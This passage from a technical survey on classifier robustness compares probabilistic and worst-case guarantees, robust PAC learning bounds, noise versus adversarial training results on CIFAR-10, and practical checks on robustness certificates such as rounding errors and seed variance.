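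*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) gives a limit of $10^{-8}$ failures per driving hour for road vehicles. A camera running at 30 frames a second records 108,000 frames an hour, so if every wrong frame caused a failure, the tolerance would have to be about $10^{-13}$, far stricter than the 0.01 to 0.1 reported in the experiments in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*. Confirming a tolerance of $10^{-13}$ for one input by plain sampling would take about 30 trillion error-free draws. The splitting method can estimate such small rates, but it does not provide a guarantee.

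A small tolerance doesn't by itself guarantee a low overall error rate, because the classifier may misclassify every perturbation of the inputs that exceed it. If 1% of inputs exceed the tolerance, the overall error rate can be 1% even when the tolerance is one in a million.

The power $q$ is harder to justify. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* objects that it has no clear relationship to the robustness of the resulting classifier. There is a partial answer in Markov's inequality, which bounds how often the loss at an input can reach a level $t$:

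$$\Pr\big(\ell(f(x+\eta),y)\ge t\big)\ \le\ \Big(\frac{N_q(x)}{t}\Big)^q.$$

With cross-entropy, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gives to the true label. When the network errs, that probability is at most one half, so the loss is at least $\ln 2$, or 0.693. A norm of 0.5 then limits the noise error rate to 72% at $q=1$, 3.8% at $q=10$ and 0.7% at $q=15$. An operator who can accept a 1% error rate and expects norms around 0.5 has a reason to choose $q=15$. These limits apply to each input separately, so the averages in the CIFAR-10 table can't be converted into error rates this way.

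Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, prove a lower bound on the probability of a correct answer under noise. They write it in terms of the divergence between two distributions, but the terms cancel to leave the mean loss divided by the smallest loss at which an error can occur. The bound is therefore Markov's inequality with $q=1$, and is usually loose.

### Rare errors and the adversary who looks for them

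The argument for these requirements is that a worst-case demand sacrifices accuracy to guard against a tiny share of perturbations. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* makes this argument precise for two classes with Gaussian inputs. For example, the inputs could have 3,072 dimensions with a standard deviation of 1 in each, and the class centres could lie on opposite sides of the origin, each at a distance of 2 from it. Perturbations could have a Euclidean length of up to 1, and 10% of inputs could belong to the first class.

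The most accurate classifier errs on 1.2% of unaltered inputs. The best linear classifier for the worst case has its boundary closer to the rarer class. It errs on 1.9% of all inputs and misses 18% of the rarer class, compared with 7% for the most accurate classifier. If the classifier may err on up to 1% of perturbations drawn uniformly from the ball, the best boundary hardly moves and the error rate stays at 1.2%. The paper proves that, for any fixed tolerance above zero, the lowest achievable share of failing inputs approaches the ordinary error rate as the number of dimensions grows. A gap between the two remains when the classifier must be correct on every perturbation.

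Verification shows a similar gain. *PROVEN* (2018) adapted a verifier based on linear bounds to certify that a classifier is correct on a random perturbation with at least a given probability, rather than on every perturbation. Accepting a probability of 99.99% allowed it to certify perturbations up to about 75% larger.

An adversary, however, looks for the perturbations on which the tolerance permits errors. In the Gaussian example, a correctly classified input passes at $\rho=0.01$ if it is at least 0.042 from the boundary, because the part of the ball beyond a plane at that distance holds only 1% of its volume. An adversary with a budget of 1 needs about 4% of it to cause an error at that distance. Tightening the tolerance to one in a million raises the required distance only to 0.086, and to about 0.13 for one in a trillion. This requirement sacrifices less accuracy than the worst-case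 one but protects poorly against attack, both because almost all of a high-dimensional ball lies close to any plane through its centre.

Trained networks can also meet the tolerance requirement on most inputs and still fail under attack. A CIFAR-10 network trained for this requirement met a 1% tolerance on 88.55% of test images, but it classified only 0.71% correctly when attacked within the same perturbation set. Zhao therefore recommends the probabilistic view for benign environments, where keeping the risk below a threshold is enough, and the worst-case view where someone may attack the system.

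## Training for each guarantee: data needed and results measured

Training lowers a loss on a finite set of examples. How well the result carries over to new inputs depends on the number of examples, the classifiers the learner can choose from, and the loss itself. For the average loss, a theory from the 1970s gives the number of examples needed. That theory fails for the worst-case loss, but it works again for several slightly weaker guarantees, with different trade-offs.

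### VC dimension and the average loss

A hypothesis class is the set of rules that a learner considers, such as all linear classifiers on images of a given size. With two labels, a class shatters a set of inputs if it contains a rule for every possible labelling of them. The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. For example, the rules on a line that return 1 above some threshold and 0 below it have VC dimension 1, because they can give a single point either label but can never label the left of two points 1 and the right one 0. Linear classifiers on $n$ coordinates have VC dimension $n+1$, which is 3,073 for CIFAR-10 images.

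A finite VC dimension makes the training error a reliable guide to the true error. A rule that errs on more than 1% of inputs labels 1,000 independent examples correctly with probability at most $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.004%. If a class has 1,001 rules, the chance that at least one rule with this error rate labels every example correctly is at most 4.3%. Most classes contain infinitely many rules, but only their labellings of the sample matter. Threshold rules produce 1,001 labellings of 1,000 points, out of $2^{1000}$ possible labellings. In general, the number of labellings grows no faster than a power of the sample size, with the VC dimension as the exponent.

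The learner can therefore pick the rule with the fewest training errors. With probability $1-\delta$, its error rate is within $\epsilon$ of the best in the class after about

$$\frac{v+\log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}$$

examples, where $v$ is the VC dimension. If some rule in the class makes no errors at all, $\epsilon^2$ becomes $\epsilon$. (These formulas and the ones below leave out constants and some logarithms.)

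The average loss over inputs and noise is an ordinary error rate on the distribution of inputs with random noise added, so a learner who trains on noisy copies can use the same formula.

A learner is *proper* if it must output a rule from the given class. Picking the rule in the class with the lowest training loss is proper, but taking a vote among rules usually isn't, because the vote may define a rule outside the class. Ordinary deep learning is proper because it searches over the weights of a fixed network and returns one setting of them.

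### A class that defeats every proper learner

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro proved in 2019 that a finite VC dimension is not enough for proper learning under the worst-case loss. Their proof uses rules that err only at isolated points. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2025), in *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance*, give a version that is easy to work through with numbers.

Suppose 1,200 inputs lie far apart on a line, all with true label 0. The class contains one rule for every choice of 600 of these inputs, which are that rule's vulnerable inputs. Each rule returns 0 almost everywhere, but it returns 1 at a sequence of isolated points that converges to each of its vulnerable inputs. No two rules return 1 at the same point.

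This class has VC dimension 1. To shatter two points, it would need one rule that labels both points 1 and another that labels only the left point 1. Two different rules would then return 1 at the left point, which the construction rules out.

The worst-case losses vary much more than the labels do. A rule's worst-case loss is 1 at each of its vulnerable inputs and 0 at the others, and for every choice of 600 of the 1,200 inputs, some rule is vulnerable at exactly those. Suppose the true distribution is uniform over 600 of the inputs, and the learner doesn't know which. One rule is vulnerable only at the other 600, so its worst-case loss is zero. The learner sees 300 different examples and can avoid rules that are vulnerable there, but it must still return a rule with 600 vulnerable inputs among the 900 it hasn't seen. Of those 900, 300 belong to the distribution. The learner can't tell which,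 so its rule will typically be vulnerable at about 200 of them, which makes the worst-case loss about one third.

More examples would help with this class, but no fixed number is enough for a class that combines copies of the construction at every size. Yet every rule in that combined class has zero average loss under continuous noise.

An improper learner may return a classifier outside the class, so it can return 0 everywhere, which is correct and robust. Montasser and colleagues proved that a robust improper learner exists for every class with a finite VC dimension. However, the best known bound on the number of examples it needs can be exponential in the VC dimension, and the learner is too complicated for practical use.

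### Comparing the learner with the best rule at a larger radius

The comparison can be relaxed by measuring the learner against the best rule at a larger radius. The adversary may still shift an input by up to $r$, but the learner's worst-case loss at radius $r$ need only come within $\epsilon$ of the best rule's worst-case loss at radius $(1+\gamma)r$. For $r=0.5$ and $\gamma=0.2$, the larger radius is 0.6. The literature calls $\gamma$ the tolerance, but it is unrelated to the tolerance $\rho$ of the previous section, which is a share of perturbations. The relaxation weakens the guarantee only slightly in practice, because practitioners rarely know the right radius to within 20%.

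*Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2023) introduced this setting and analysed the common recipe of training on randomly perturbed examples, then taking a vote among the trained rule's predictions at points near each new input. Randomized smoothing with noisy training images follows this recipe. The paper shows that the recipe can fail without the tolerance, but works with it whenever some rule in the class has zero worst-case loss at the larger radius. However, the number of examples needed grows like $(1+1/\gamma)^{O(d)}$ in $d$ dimensions. For $\gamma=0.2$ and a CIFAR-10 image ($d=3072$), taking the exponent to be $d$ gives $6^{3072}$, or about $10^{2390}$. A second algorithm in the paper needs a number of examples that grows only in proportion to $d$, but it relies on an intricate compression scheme.

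The 2025 algorithm achieves similar growth with two simple steps.

1. Choose the rule $\hat h$ in the class with the lowest worst-case loss on the training examples, using the larger radius $(1+\gamma)r$.
2. For a new input $z$, return the label that $\hat h$ gives to most of the ball of radius $\gamma r$ around $z$.

The vote solves the problem of isolated errors. Suppose an adversary moves an input $x$ to a point $z$ within distance $r$, and the vote at $z$ is wrong. Then $\hat h$ errs on at least half of the small ball around $z$. By the triangle inequality, that ball lies inside the ball of radius $(1+\gamma)r$ around $x$, and it fills a share

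$$\left(\frac{\gamma}{1+\gamma}\right)^d$$

of it. So $\hat h$ must err on at least half that share of the larger ball.

On the line from the first section, for example, with $r=0.5$ and $\gamma=0.2$, the vote covers a window of width 0.2 and the larger ball is the interval [−0.6, 0.6]. A wrong vote requires errors over a length of at least 0.1, or a twelfth of the interval. The classifier that errs only on [0.300, 0.301] has errors over a length of just 0.001, so its vote is right everywhere.

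Since only sizeable error regions matter, a finite set of test points can stand in for the whole perturbation set. For any class with a finite VC dimension, there is a finite set of points in the larger ball that hits every error region of the required size, whichever rule in the class produced it. Checking $k$ points per input raises the VC dimension that governs the loss from $v$ to at most about $v\log k$. The number $k$ grows exponentially with the dimension, but only its logarithm enters the bound. If some rule has zero worst-case loss at the larger radius, the algorithm needs about

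$$\frac{v\,\big(\log v+d\log(1+1/\gamma)\big)+\log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon}$$

examples. The finite set appears only in the proof, so the learner never has to construct it.

A sample size that grows linearly with the dimension is far smaller than $10^{2390}$, but it's still large for images. With $v=3{,}073$, $d=3{,}072$, $\gamma=0.2$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, the formula gives about 1.7 billion examples, about 5,500 times as many as the corresponding formula for ordinary errors. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. The first step is also infeasible for deep networks, so adversarial training instead uses the highest loss that an attack finds. The theorem supports the general approach of robust training followed by a vote, but it gives no guarantee for any network trained today.

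If no rule in the class is perfectly robust, Ashtiani and colleagues replace the vote with a classifier that moves each input to the nearest grid point and returns the label there. The number of examples needed grows with $1/\epsilon^2$. Unlabelled data can replace some of the labelled examples. One of their algorithms tries every labelling of the unlabelled inputs, keeps one rule for each labelling that some rule fits robustly, and uses the labelled examples only to choose among these rules. The number of labelled examples needed then depends on how many inputs the class can *robustly* label in every possible way, which may be far fewer than the VC dimension. (The theorem's bound on labelled examples omits a factor of roughly $d\log d$ that appears in its proof.) The result bounds the data needed, but the algorithm is impractical because 1,000 unlabelled images have $2^{1000}$ possible labellings.

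### Why tolerance doesn't rescue a proper learner

The voted rule generally lies outside the class, which Ashtiani and colleagues prove is unavoidable. In the class with 1,200 inputs, the error points come arbitrarily close to each vulnerable input, so a rule that fails at radius 0.6 also fails at 0.5 and at 0.001. The tolerance therefore changes none of the losses, and a proper learner does as badly as before. By contrast, taking the local vote of any rule in the class removes all its isolated errors and leaves the constant answer 0.

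Some classes can be learned without the vote. Raman and colleagues show that minimizing the worst-case training loss is enough if every perturbation a rule misclassifies lies in a ball of some fixed size where the rule misclassifies every point. Linear classifiers meet this condition because every point on the wrong side of their flat boundary is an error. For such classes, proper learning works if the learner trains on a somewhat larger perturbation set than the one used to evaluate it.

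### Is this the same as facing a smoothed adversary?

Ashtiani and colleagues also interpret their result in terms of an adversary who shifts the input before uniform noise from the small ball is added. They state that learning against this smoothed adversary is "exactly the problem of tolerantly robust learning", but the two problems are closely related, not identical.

In the class with isolated errors, every rule has a smoothed loss of zero, because uniform noise hits an isolated point with probability zero. A proper learner can therefore succeed against the smoothed adversary by returning any rule in the class, without seeing any examples. But Ashtiani and colleagues prove that no proper learner solves the tolerant problem for such classes.

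One direction of the equivalence holds if the learner can take a vote. A vote at $z$ is wrong only if at least half of the noisy copies are misclassified, so the worst-case loss of the voted rule is at most twice the smoothed loss of the original rule. By the inequality from the first section, the smoothed loss is at most the worst-case loss at radius $(1+\gamma)r$. Suppose some rule has zero worst-case loss at the larger radius, and a learner finds a rule whose smoothed loss averages 1% over inputs. Its local vote then has an average worst-case loss of at most 2% at radius $r$. If even the best rule makes errors, the factor of two also applies to its loss, and the argument no longer gives the tolerant guarantee.

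Conversely, a good solution to the tolerant problem may do badly against the smoothed adversary. The classifier on the line that errs from 0.55 upward solves the tolerant problem perfectly for $r=0.5$, but its smoothed loss is 0.25. Protection against shift plus noise requires running the tolerant learner with $r=0.6$ and comparing it with the best rule at an even larger radius.

### What the share-of-perturbations requirement does for learning

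Requiring a classifier to be right on all but a share $\rho$ of perturbations also allows isolated errors, which might make learning easy. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* gives some support for this. For any small threshold, it constructs a class of classifiers for which learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning when $\rho$ is above the threshold. When $\rho$ is below the threshold, including in the worst case, learning needs more examples, and the number grows without limit as the threshold shrinks.

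Raman and colleagues prove a result that seems to contradict this. For every $\rho$ below 1, there is a class with VC dimension at most 1 that no proper learner can learn under the same requirement. The perturbation sets are ordinary balls, and the noise is uniform over them.

In their construction, every rule in the class errs on a common region that has probability exactly $\rho$ within each input's perturbation set. Each rule also has its own tiny error regions, shared with no other rule, near some inputs. With $\rho=0.01$, the common region alone uses up the 1% of perturbations on which a rule is allowed to be wrong, so a rule exceeds the limit only at inputs near its own error regions. The losses then form the same patterns as in the worst-case construction. Raman and colleagues show that for any number of examples $m$, there is such a class in which any proper learner fails on more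 than an eighth of inputs with probability at least one in seven, although some rule in the class fails on none.

The two results are compatible because each concerns a class chosen for its proof. In the favourable class, the troublesome errors take up less than the tolerance, so the relaxed requirement allows them. In the unfavourable class, the common region already uses up the tolerance, so a tiny extra region determines whether the rule passes. Neither the shape of the perturbation set nor the noise separates the two cases. The favourable result shows that a tolerance can reduce the number of examples needed, but it doesn't establish that it will do so for the class an engineer uses.

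Proper learning fails here because the loss has a sharp threshold. When the noise error rate rises from 1% to 1.0001%, the loss changes from 0 to 1, and no realistic sample can detect such a small difference. Raman and colleagues prove that proper learning works again for any loss that changes gradually with the noise error rate, such as the conditional value at risk of the 0-1 loss, $\min(m(x)/\rho,\,1)$. The guarantee for this loss requires a number of examples proportional to $v/(\rho\epsilon)^2$, so at $\rho=0.01$ the bound is about 10,000 times as large as for the plain average.

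Learning also works if the learner passes or fails at $\rho=1\%$ but is compared with the best rule at the stricter threshold of 0.5%. The proof uses a ramp loss that is 0 for noise error rates up to 0.5%, rises linearly to 1 at 1%, and stays at 1 above that. At every input, the ramp loss is at least the loss at 1% and at most the loss at 0.5%, so a learner that minimizes the 0.5% loss on the training set also gets a low average ramp loss there. Because the ramp is gradual, its average on new inputs is close to its average on the training set, which bounds the share of new inputs that fail at 1%. The number of examples needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between the two thresholds, here 0.005.

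The same argument gives a theoretical basis for using adversarial training against noise. If a learner picks the rule with the lowest worst-case loss on about $v/(\rho\epsilon)^2$ training examples, the share of new inputs on which that rule's error rate under noise exceeds the tolerance $\rho$ is at most $\epsilon$ above the lowest worst-case loss in the class. This holds for any fixed noise distribution on the perturbation set, even one unknown to the learner. But the bound is relative to the best worst-case rule. If that rule fails under attack on half of all inputs, the learner's rule could fail under noise on half of them too, even if another rule in the class would fail on only 5%.

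### What noise training and adversarial training achieve

*PRBench* (Zhang et al.) compares 13 training methods. The simplest robust training adds one random perturbation to each training image, while standard adversarial training adds a perturbation found with ten gradient steps. On CIFAR-10, both used perturbations of up to 8/255, or about 0.03, in the maximum norm.

For a ResNet-18, training on uniform noise gives a clean accuracy of 94.17%, a success rate of 99.12% under uniform noise of size 0.03, and 0% accuracy under AutoAttack. Standard adversarial training gives 83.83%, 99.63% and 46.34% on the same three measures. Zhang and colleagues conclude that robustness to noise is a by-product of adversarial training, and cautiously suggest that there may be little practical need for training methods aimed at noise.

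However, the noise figures count only the images that each network classifies correctly without noise. The adversarially trained network's 99.63% therefore excludes the 1,617 of 10,000 test images that it mislabels without noise, while the noise-trained network's figure excludes only 583. Zhang and colleagues justify leaving such images out by quoting earlier work, according to which a misclassified input should have a robustness of zero. But that is a reason to count these images as failures rather than drop them. Multiplying each success rate by the network's clean accuracy does so, and gives 93.3% for noise training and 83.5% for adversarial training.

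The table shows several methods with this correction applied. KL-PGD searches for the alteration to an image that most changes the network's output probabilities, then trains on the altered image in the usual way. AT-PR runs several attacks and trains on the misclassified image that lies in the largest region where every image is misclassified.

| Training | No noise | Noise of size 0.03, all images | Noise of size 0.12, all images | AutoAttack | Seconds per epoch |
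|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 92.6% | 44.6% | 0% | 3 |
| Uniform noise | 94.2% | 93.3% | 66.4% | 0% | 3 |
| Gaussian noise | 93.3% | 92.8% | 79.6% | – | – |
| Conditional value at risk | 89.9% | 88.7% | 61.4% | 0% | 61 |
| Standard adversarial | 83.8% | 83.5% | 79.5% | 46.3% | 30 |
| KL-PGD | 87.6% | 87.2% | 82.9% | 44.8% | 27 |
| AT-PR | 86.4% | 86.1% | 82.4% | 44.0% | 160 |

At the small noise level, even ordinary training beats every adversarial method in the table. Results are similar at the 1% tolerance. Counting misclassified images as failures, 89.4% of images pass after uniform-noise training, 85.2% after ordinary training and 82.2% after standard adversarial training. In these results, adversarial training makes correct answers slightly more stable, but it produces about ten percentage points fewer correct answers to begin with.

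Uniform-noise training loses its lead over standard adversarial training as the noise gets stronger. Its accuracy is higher at size 0.08 (85.6% against 82.1%) but lower at 0.1 (77.5% against 81.0%) and 0.12 (66.4% against 79.5%). An operator whose images have noise of size 0.03 or 0.12 would get more correct answers from adversarial training only if more than about 43% of the images had the stronger noise.

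The reversal also depends on the training noise and the network. Noise of size 0.12 is nearly four times as large as the uniform noise used in training. An operator who expected noise that large would normally train on it, but none of the noise-trained networks in this comparison were trained that way. Training on Gaussian noise removes the deficit under uniform test noise, scoring 79.6% against 79.5% for adversarial training, but adversarial training leads by 76.7% to 65.8% when the test noise is also Gaussian. Zhang and colleagues also tested five transformers that started from pretrained weights, and in four of them uniform-noise training stays ahead even at 0.12. The largest of them classifies 89.1% of draws correctly after uniform-noise training and 85.6% after standard adversarial training.

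On this evidence, adversarial training protects against unanticipated noise and is the only training method in the table that preserves any accuracy under a strong attack. When the noise is small and there is no attack, training on images with added noise gives higher accuracy and takes a tenth as long.

Training on the conditional value at risk takes 20 times as long as uniform-noise training and is less accurate at both noise levels. It also meets the 1% tolerance on fewer images, 83.2% against 89.4%, although it was designed for that requirement. The network appears partly robust under a 20-step gradient attack, with an accuracy of 33.45%, but a different 20-step attack reduces this to zero.

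The benchmark also shows that the worst-case loss is harder to learn from a fixed set of examples. After standard adversarial training, accuracy under the 20-step attack is 25.0 points higher on training images than on test images. The corresponding gap for noise of size 0.03 is 11.4 points, or 4.8 with uniform-noise training. The theory would lead us to expect this pattern, although the pattern can arise without the theory's strange classes. Adding a penalty that keeps the scores on clean and attacked images close shrinks the gap under attack to 8.4 points but lowers clean accuracy to 74.0%.

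### An attempt to aim adversarial training at noise

In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (PAT), Zhang and colleagues (a different group, with two members in common) try to adapt adversarial training to noise. PAT starts from a random image and takes 100 steps. Each step adds a little noise, then follows a gradient that raises the loss while pulling the image back towards the original. The network trains on the resulting images, each weighted by $e^{-\beta\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the image's loss, so that images with higher loss count for less.

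The steps are meant to sample images in proportion to their probability under noise multiplied by $e^{c\ell}$, with $c=0.42$. If $\beta$ equals $c$ and there are many samples for each image, the weights exactly cancel the bias toward high losses, leaving the gradient of the loss averaged over plain noise. A learner could estimate that gradient by adding noise to the images, without any attack.

In practice, PAT is far from this ideal. It draws one sample per image and sets $\beta$ to 0.001, because larger values would put nearly all the weight on the easiest images. At this setting, an image with a loss of 10 gets a weight only 1% lower than an image with a loss of 0. The sampling also uses much less noise than the theory assumes. For a step size of 0.3, the standard formula gives a noise standard deviation of $\sqrt{2\times0.3}$, or 0.77, at each step, but the experiments use 0.001. With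 so little noise, the procedure amounts to an ordinary gradient search for a nearby image with a high loss. PAT is best understood as a form of adversarial training with a soft limit on distance and almost equal weights on the images.

Its results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, shown in the table, fit that description. The published noise figures exceed the clean accuracy, so here too they cover only images classified correctly without noise. The last two columns again count misclassified images as failures. Clean logit pairing is adversarial training with a penalty on the difference between the scores for clean and attacked images.

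| Training | No noise | Under a 20-step attack | Noise of size 0.1, all images | Noise of size 0.2, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial | 82.0% | 45.8% | 78.1% | 63.2% |
| Clean logit pairing | 83.2% | 44.1% | 79.4% | 65.6% |
| PAT | 82.4% | 32.5% | 78.8% | 66.5% |

PAT scores 0.7 points higher than standard adversarial training at the smaller noise level and 3.3 points higher at the larger one, but 13 points lower under attack. Clean logit pairing does better than PAT both at the smaller noise level and under attack.

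Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the gain to the weights. In their largest example, a wide residual network on the 100-class data set CIFAR-100, removing the weights lowers the success rate at noise size 0.2 from 67.12% to 63.98%. But weights that differ by about 1% are unlikely to cause a three-point change, and with a ResNet-18 on the same data, removing them raises the success rate from 59.78% to 59.83%. The tables give one number for each setting and no measure of variation between training runs, so chance could account for much of the difference.

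The comparison also omits a network trained on noisy images, which is the most obvious baseline. PAT takes about seven minutes per epoch on one GPU, or nearly 12 hours for a full run. In *PRBench*, an epoch of noise training took three seconds, though on different hardware.

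## Checking a certificate against its intended use

A valid certificate may not support the decision someone wants to base on it. The checks below are ordered roughly from least to most work.

### Is the certified prediction correct?

A certificate shows only that a prediction is stable. Cullen and colleagues point out that even a classifier that ignores its input therefore gets a certificate at every input.

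An input that an adversary has already altered can also have a certificate. For the classifier on the line that errs from 0.4 upward, if an adversary moves the input from 0 to 1, the wrong label gets a radius of 0.6. The certificate is valid because the nearest change of label is 0.6 away, but that is the distance back to the correct answer. Cullen and colleagues conclude that a certificate doesn't show whether anyone has tampered with the input. Altered inputs may tend to have smaller radii, since they often lie close to a boundary, but no theorem supports relying on this.

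Certified accuracy counts a certificate only when the predicted label is correct. This works for comparing classifiers on a test set, but in use nobody knows the true labels. In the ImageNet experiment of Zargarbashi and colleagues, randomized smoothing certified 70.1% of images at radius 0.14, but its certified accuracy was 56.1%, so about one certificate in five was for a wrong label.

Knowing the adversary's budget allows a better response. Suppose the adversary can shift an input by at most $\varepsilon$, and the system accepts a prediction only if it can certify the input it *receives* at radius $\varepsilon$. The original input lies within that radius, so the classifier gives it the same label, and the attack has not changed the prediction. In the example on the line, an adversary with a budget of 0.5 can move the input no farther than the point 0.5, where the certified radius is only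 0.1, so a system that requires a radius of 0.5 rejects it. An accepted prediction can still be wrong, but only if the classifier was already wrong on the original.

A certificate computed on the received text has to cover the reverse of the adversary's edits. If the adversary inserts words, the certificate has to cover deletions, because deleting those words recovers the original text.

To run this check, the operator measures the certified accuracy and the share of labelled test inputs that get a certificate. A large gap between them means that many inputs are certified but misclassified.

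### Does the perturbation set cover the expected changes?

For this check, the tester applies the expected change to some test inputs and measures its size in the certificate's norm. This doesn't require running the network.

Brightening a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels by one level out of 255 shifts it by a Euclidean distance of 1.5. Brightening it by ten levels, which few people would notice, shifts it by 15, far beyond any radius in the previous sections. A maximum-norm certificate at 8/255 does cover brightening by up to eight levels, but it doesn't cover rotation, which can change pixels next to a sharp edge from black to white, as the sideways shift of the striped image did. Cullen and colleagues note that norm-based certificates are unlikely to cover rotations and translations. An operator who expects these changes needs a certificate for the transformation itself. *Randomized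 Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) notes that some such certificates exist.

Units cause a similar mismatch. Many image networks divide each colour value by about 0.225 before the first layer. A radius of 0.5 measured after that step is equivalent to a radius of only about 0.11 in the original image.

A certificate for text may cover a set number of changes to characters or to tokens, which are the words and word fragments that a language model processes. Replacing "buy" with "purchase" takes seven character edits, so a certificate for five character edits doesn't cover it, although a certificate for one changed word would. Neither certificate covers rewriting a whole sentence.

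### Does the set contain inputs with a different true label?

The set of changes a certificate covers can also be too large. Inserting "not" into "I would recommend this film" reverses its meaning. If a certificate guarantees that a sentiment classifier will still label this sentence "positive" after any one-word insertion, it guarantees an error on the new sentence.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, use this to derive a limit for detectors of harmful prompts. They define $K$ as the smallest number of tokens whose information someone must remove to make a request harmless. If a request needs both a harmful action and a target, $K$ is 2, and the correct label can stay the same for at most $K-1=1$ change. By their own annotation of 50 harmful prompts, this limit averages 2.12 tokens. A detector can have a larger certified radius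 only if it keeps flagging some requests that are no longer harmful.

For images, the tester can measure the distance from each test image to the nearest one with a different label. If a certified radius reaches that neighbour, the certificate guarantees an error on one of the two images. Even if none does, the perturbation set may contain other images that people would label differently, so it's also worth having people label some altered images at the edge of the budget.

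### Is the deployed system the certified one?

A certificate from randomized smoothing applies to a vote over noisy copies of an image at one noise level. It doesn't apply to a single run of the base classifier on the clean image, or to a vote that discards some of the noisy copies without counting them in the total. An operator can check for such differences by running the certified test inputs through the deployed system and comparing the labels and vote shares with the recorded ones.

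The noise also has to be new for every query. Zargarbashi and colleagues assume that the adversary doesn't know the noise when choosing the shift. A system that saves time by reusing 100 stored noise patterns breaks this assumption, because an adversary can search for a shift that defeats those 100 patterns. Repeating a query is an easy way to detect this fault. If a class gets about 60% of 1,000 votes, its count should vary by about 15 each time the same input is queried, but with stored noise the count stays the same.

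The system also needs a plan for inputs on which the classifier abstains. If it passes them to an uncertified backup model, an adversary who can force an abstention can attack the backup instead.

### Does the proof survive rounding?

Most proofs assume exact real numbers, but computers round. In the usual 32-bit format, the representable numbers near 100 million are 8 apart. Suppose a network adds 100 million to a score between 1 and 3 and later subtracts it. In exact arithmetic the result is at least 1, so a verifier can prove that the score is positive. But the computer rounds the sum back to 100 million and returns 0.

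*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (Le and Cao, 2026) summarizes documented failures of network verifiers. Jia and Rinard found an efficient way to produce counterexamples to incorrect robustness claims, and showed how to build networks that exploit weaknesses in verifiers. On a benchmark by Manino and colleagues, 3% of the verdicts from verification tools were wrong, though the benchmark targets rounding errors, so the rate for ordinary networks may be lower. The 2025 competition for network verifiers showed that the same verification can give different results on different hardware.

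One repair is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the computed interval always contains the exact one. This accounts for rounding in the verifier but not in the deployed network. A standard bound on the error from adding $n$ products in 32-bit arithmetic is about $6\times10^{-8}\,n$ times the sum of their absolute values. For 3,072 products whose absolute values sum to 100, that is 0.018. An error of this size in the final score could not overturn a proven margin of 0.5, but it could overturn one of 0.001. Errors in earlier layers can grow, so a full analysis has to track them through to the output. The most thorough repair is to verify the deployed program's exact sequence of operations, which takes more computation.

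Rounding can also break randomized smoothing. Suppose a computer could only produce noise in multiples of 0.1. Noisy copies of the input 0 would then never coincide with noisy copies of 0.05. A base classifier could give one label to multiples of 0.1 and another to everything else. The vote at 0 would be unanimous and the certified radius large, yet the answer would change at 0.05. Real noise has much finer steps, but the same failure can occur. The system can prevent this by rounding every noisy value to a fixed, much coarser grid before passing it to the base classifier, which removes nearly all of the information in the last digits.

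Cullen and colleagues recommend learning from differential privacy, which protects personal data by adding noise. In that field, too, researchers found attacks that exploit rounding in real implementations, even though the underlying theory is sound.

### Would another training run or test sample change the figure?

Le and Cao trained ten small networks on MNIST that differed only in the random seed. They stopped each run once test accuracy reached 99.4%, so the networks were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. Then they ran a leading verifier on each network, using the same 100 test images.

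| Maximum-norm radius | Average share certified | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |

The best and worst seeds differed by as much as 83 points. On a second data set, of Mars photographs with and without frost, the standard deviation was between 4.9 and 11.8 points. Le and Cao compare these figures with 11 papers on certified robustness, whose largest reported improvements range from 2 to 10 points. None of the papers gives a confidence interval, and Le and Cao call such improvements unconvincing.

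The seed effect on MNIST is far too large to be due to chance, but the comparison with the other papers is weaker. Le and Cao did not train their networks for certification, and they chose radii at which the certified share falls steeply, where small differences between networks have the greatest effect. They also count an image as uncertified if the verifier runs out of time after five minutes, so some seeds may produce networks that are only harder to verify, not less robust. Networks trained for certification could vary much less, but checking this would require repeating the experiment on them. If the standard deviation were 28.9 points, telling apart two methods that differ by 10 points would take about 67 training runs of each.

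Le and Cao also split the 100 images into halves and tested whether the seeds that did well on one half did well on the other. The correlation between the halves was at least 0.966 on MNIST but fell as low as 0.311 on the Mars images, and they conclude that the advantage of a good seed may not carry over to new data. However, with only 50 images in each half, chance moves each share by about seven points, which is more than the typical spread between seeds on the Mars images, so one would expect a weak correlation even if some seeds really are better.

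An operator who deploys one network needs the figure for that network. Le and Cao object to picking the best seed because this amounts to tuning on the test set. They are right if the operator uses the same images to choose the network and to report its figure, but measuring the chosen network on new images removes the bias. With a hundred images, the margin of error is about ten percentage points. Every retrained version needs a new certificate.

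### When worst-case reasoning is called for

People assume the worst case either because someone is searching for a failure or because most possibilities lead to failure, so even a random one probably will. These two reasons are easy to confuse.

Even if 99% of the allowed perturbations are harmless, that gives no protection against an adversary who searches well, because the adversary can find one of the others. If 60% of perturbations cause an error and nobody is searching, the classifier usually fails, but a worst-case proof isn't needed to discover this. A handful of random draws reveals the problem, and a few thousand measure the error rate.

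A common objection is that worst-case assumptions often make a machine learning problem impossible to solve. No classifier is right on every possible input, and resisting even a fairly limited adversary may require a large loss of accuracy. The solution is to assume the worst about one part of the problem and use ordinary statistics for the rest, as certified accuracy already does. The operator then has to decide which part the adversary controls.

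### A camera with known sensor noise

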